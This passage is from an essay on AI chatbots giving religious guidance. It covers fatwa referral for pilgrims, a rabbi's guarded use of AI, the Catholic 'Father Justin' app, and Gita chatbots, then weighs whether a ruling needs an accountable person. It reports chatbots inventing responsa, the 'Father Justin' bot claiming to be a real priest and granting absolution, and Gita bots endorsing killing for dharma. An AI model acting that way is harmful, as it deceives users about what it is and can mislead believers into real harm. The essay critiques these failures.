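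Referral has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the system detects when its answer is uncertain, and models given related but insufficient passages often answer confidently. A pilgrim with an unusual medical condition might get the ordinary rule and never reach a mufti. It would be safer to refer certain kinds of question automatically, whatever the model's confidence. Second, referral requires enough muftis to answer the questions. If pilgrims asked 20,000 questions a day and the system referred 5% of them, muftis would have 1,000 to answer. At ten minutes each, that would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

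Nobody has tested the proposal, and it has no official status. The study analyses documents and includes no data from pilgrims or muftis. At the time of writing, the researchers knew of no official Malaysian scheme in which AI generated fatwa guidance. But other Malaysian academics set the same limit. AIBIG's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from a university institute, accepts AI as support for research but rules out giving it a mufti's authority.

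### A rabbi who uses AI almost every day

Jewish law, or halakha, also develops through scholars' answers to questions, known as responsa. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports a lesson in which Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads the Moriah Yeshiva in Israel, described his experience with AI. He tries something with it nearly every day, and almost every time he asks a complex question, he finds fabricated information, including references to nonexistent responsa with believable book titles. He keeps using it "because it gets half the things right".

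Harel's reason makes more sense given that he checks what AI tells him. He recently received a question that he could not find explicitly discussed in the Shulchan Aruch, the standard code of Jewish law. AI suggested a direction, and he then studied the earlier and later authorities himself and consulted another rabbi. An expert who checks everything loses some time on a false lead, but a true one may save him hours. The tenant or the car buyer, who would act on the answer, could not use a tool with that error rate in the same way.

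Harel divides halakhic work into four parts, and his view of AI differs for each.

| Kind of work | What Harel allows |
|---|---|
| Providing information | Useful help, if someone checks the sources in the books |
| Deciding between opinions | Not for AI |
| Applying the law to a complex case | A starting point for discussion, but no ruling |
| Developing rulings on new issues | A starting point for discussion, but no ruling |

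The division is more useful than a plain yes or no because it marks where the help has to stop. He is strictest about choosing between authorities. A model that gives one opinion as the answer makes that choice for the user, perhaps without showing that there was a choice.

Harel mentioned two articles in *Techumin*, a Torah journal, about whether AI could ever be a halakhic authority. One rejects the possibility and the other explores what future systems might do, but by his account both authors agree that nobody should rely on today's systems for rulings. His own objection, which would still apply to better models, is that a halakhic authority needs humility and reverence for Heaven. Harel says he is afraid of giving a wrong answer when people come to him, and he does not count a chatbot's apology as humility. He speaks for himself and not for a rabbinical court or council, so other rabbis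 may well set different limits.

### "Father Justin"

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American nonprofit that explains and defends the Catholic faith, released an app with an animated priest called Father Justin. According to America Magazine (2024), its IT director said the character honoured real priests and had an "authoritative yet approachable" manner, and that the organisation was confident users would not mistake it for a human. In his backstory, Father Justin had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to a diocese in Assisi. The launch announcement also said he was no substitute for talking to a priest, the Catholic Herald reported.

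The character did not keep to that. When a journalist from Futurism asked, it claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi (Al-Sibai, in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*). According to the Church Times, a journalist from The Pillar, a Catholic news site, got some correct answers about the faith and then a simulated confession with absolution and a penance. A writer for The Lamp found that in ordinary conversation the bot said clearly that it could not forgive sins, but other users got absolution by asking for it. One user reported that it approved of baptising someone with Gatorade.

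The Gatorade answer is an ordinary error that a better model or a check against Catholic teaching could prevent. The absolution is a different problem because, in Catholic teaching, the words have no effect unless a priest says them. The bot recited the standard formula, so its wording may have been accurate, but a user who believed the absolution was valid might put off a real confession.

On 24 April, within days of the launch, Catholic Answers dropped the title "Father" from its AI character, leaving the name "Justin", and promised a new lay character within about a week. Its president joked that nobody had laicised Justin because he was never a real priest. The organisation kept the project and told OSV News it was "no less resolved" to use the technology (Christian (2024), in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*).

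The change addressed the claim to an office but would not by itself have made the answers more accurate. Catholic Answers is a Catholic publisher, not a church authority, so its response to criticism does not establish what the Church permits.

### Scripture chatbots that condoned violence

In 2023 The Quint, an Indian news site, reported that several chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita condoned violence. One of them described disbelievers as "doomed to destruction". The Quint also reported that a chatbot based on the Qur'an had earlier advised users to "kill the polytheist". Atheist Republic's *Hindu AI Chatbots Justify Violence Using Religious Texts* reports that GitaGPT, asked whether it was justified to kill someone to protect dharma (righteousness or religious duty), answered yes and cited a line from the Gita. Another Gita chatbot agreed. Atheist Republic campaigns against religion,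 but its account fits The Quint's report.

One of the developers blamed the answers on the setting of the Gita, a battlefield where the god Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight his own relatives. The setting explains the answers but does not excuse them. A reader who learns the Gita from a teacher learns who is speaking to whom, and many Hindus read the battle as an image of an inner struggle. A chatbot that turns a line spoken to Arjuna into advice for a stranger has applied a real verse to the wrong situation, and checking the wording would not catch the error.

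Early versions of GitaGPT gave such answers in Krishna's voice, according to Tabla, a Singapore newspaper. This made matters worse, because a devout user may find it much harder to argue with a god than with a priest. GitaGPT's creator, Vikas Sahu, later added safeguards, saying that he had come to see the project as a matter of conscience as well as code. A simple way to test whether they work would be to ask the current version the 2023 question in several different wordings.

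### Whether a ruling needs a person

Most of these authorities argue that a ruling needs someone who is qualified and accountable. Their argument combines several requirements, which better AI would affect differently.

| Requirement | Who states it | Could a more accurate system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the sources | Dar Al-Ifta, Harel | Yes, and tests can measure it |
| Sound reasoning from them | Dar Al-Ifta, Harel | Possibly |
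| Understanding the questioner's situation | Dar Al-Ifta, ‘Ayyad, Harel | Partly, if it asks and the user answers fully |
| A teacher or received tradition | Indonesian ministry, Harel | No |
| Faith, uprightness or reverence | Dar Al-Ifta, Harel | No |
| Responsibility for the answer | ‘Ayyad, Indonesian ministry, Harel | No, though an institution might accept it |

The first three rows can be tested against evidence. Harel's invented responsa and Dar Al-Ifta's complaint about contradictory answers concern faults that newer models or better retrieval could reduce. These faults are real at present, but uneven. GPT-4o, for instance, did noticeably better on Hanafi than on Maliki questions. If error rates fell far enough, this part of the argument would lose most of its force. Dar Al-Ifta's wording allows for that, since it says no *current* application matches a mufti's flexibility.

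The next two rows would not change. If a mufti and a chatbot gave the car buyer the same correct answer, word for word, only the mufti's would be a fatwa by Dar Al-Ifta's criteria, because the chatbot is not an accountable Muslim of upright character. Rabbani reaches the same conclusion in *What Is the Ruling on Relying on AI for Religious Answers?*, based on a verse that tells believers to verify news brought by an evildoer. He argues that Muslims have preserved their religion by passing it on through trustworthy people, so they must also verify that the source is upright.

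Whether the buyer should care is a religious question that benchmarks can't settle. The identical words serve him equally well if he only wants to avoid a forbidden loan, but not if he believes that obeying God includes asking those whom God has told him to ask. Some Christians make a related point about effort. Scientific American quotes the theologian Ilia Delio, of Villanova University, who calls religious chatbots "shortcuts to God" and thinks they undermine spiritual benefits. On that view, a user who gets an answer too easily can lose some of those benefits even if the answer is correct.

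A good objection to requiring a human to make the judgement is that believers already rely on books, which have neither reverence nor a teacher. The usual reply would be that a book of fatwas passes on the judgement of the scholar who wrote it. But a system that returns a scholar's fatwa word for word does the same. The problem arises when the model combines several fatwas or applies one to new facts, because then nobody qualified has made the judgement. Even a verbatim fatwa may not fit the reader's case.

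Responsibility is the requirement an institution could come closest to meeting. For a service limited to common questions, a council could have scholars approve a fixed set of answers, with a named person responsible for each. It could not approve in advance everything a language model might write, but it could still accept responsibility for the service as a whole, have scholars read samples, publish the errors and send corrections to users who had received wrong answers. Berita Harian reports that answers from ChatHPT, Muhammadiyah's service, do not have the standing of official fatwas, so the service does not go this far.

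Responsibility does not guarantee accuracy. The lawyers in Charlotin's database were fully accountable for their briefs, and many still failed to check them. In its ruling, Dar Al-Ifta quotes the scholar al-Nawawi as saying that a mufti risks making mistakes. An accountable adviser has a reason to be careful, and the questioner can go back to him or complain about him. But Dar Al-Ifta gives no error rate for muftis, so its ruling does not show that they are right more often than a good AI system.

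These institutions also have an interest in the outcome. In *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, Koru (2026), a writer on Turkish politics, remarks that the clergy will naturally argue that believers who use AI cannot replace them. Their claims about AI's performance therefore deserve as much scrutiny as those of a company selling it. Their interest does not refute the claim that a ruling requires a person, which has to be judged by each religion's own teaching.

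### People with no scholar to ask

The strongest practical reply is that many people cannot reach a qualified adviser. *Fatwā and AI*, a literature review, accepts that chatbots lack empathy but expects them to make religious guidance faster and more widely available, particularly in remote areas. Distance is only one obstacle. A feature reposted by Madan describes GitaGPT users who feel cut off from their community, elders and temples. The hospital administrator in Leeds had an imam but did not want to pester him.

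For such people, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. Koru tracked Turkish Google searches for "caiz mi", which means "is it religiously permitted?". These searches rose steeply from the mid-2000s and began to fall in the 2020s, and he guesses that people are now asking chatbots instead. Turkey has a large state bureaucracy, Diyanet, whose job includes answering such questions, but by his account many people treated its opinion as one among many that they found online. A chatbot that cited Diyanet accurately might bring these users closer to a recognised authority than their searches did, but it might equally encourage them to keep rephrasing the question until they got permission.

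Lack of access makes a refusal more harmful. But where a mistake would do serious harm, it only slightly lowers the confidence a system should need before answering, as calculated earlier. A believer in a remote village has good reason to ask a chatbot how to perform the washing before prayer, but much less reason to let it decide whether she is still married.

Some people who think they have no access to a scholar may be able to reach one by email. Dar Al-Ifta's website is available in eight languages, including Urdu, Swahili and Hausa, and lists an address for questions. A chatbot could help an isolated user find such a service and explain the facts clearly, which is among the uses ‘Ayyad recommends. The car buyer can wait a few days for a reply before he signs, but the pilgrim whose group leaves Mecca in the morning may not be able to. If no mufti answers in time, an official Hajj resolution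 quoted in full is probably the best guidance she will get.
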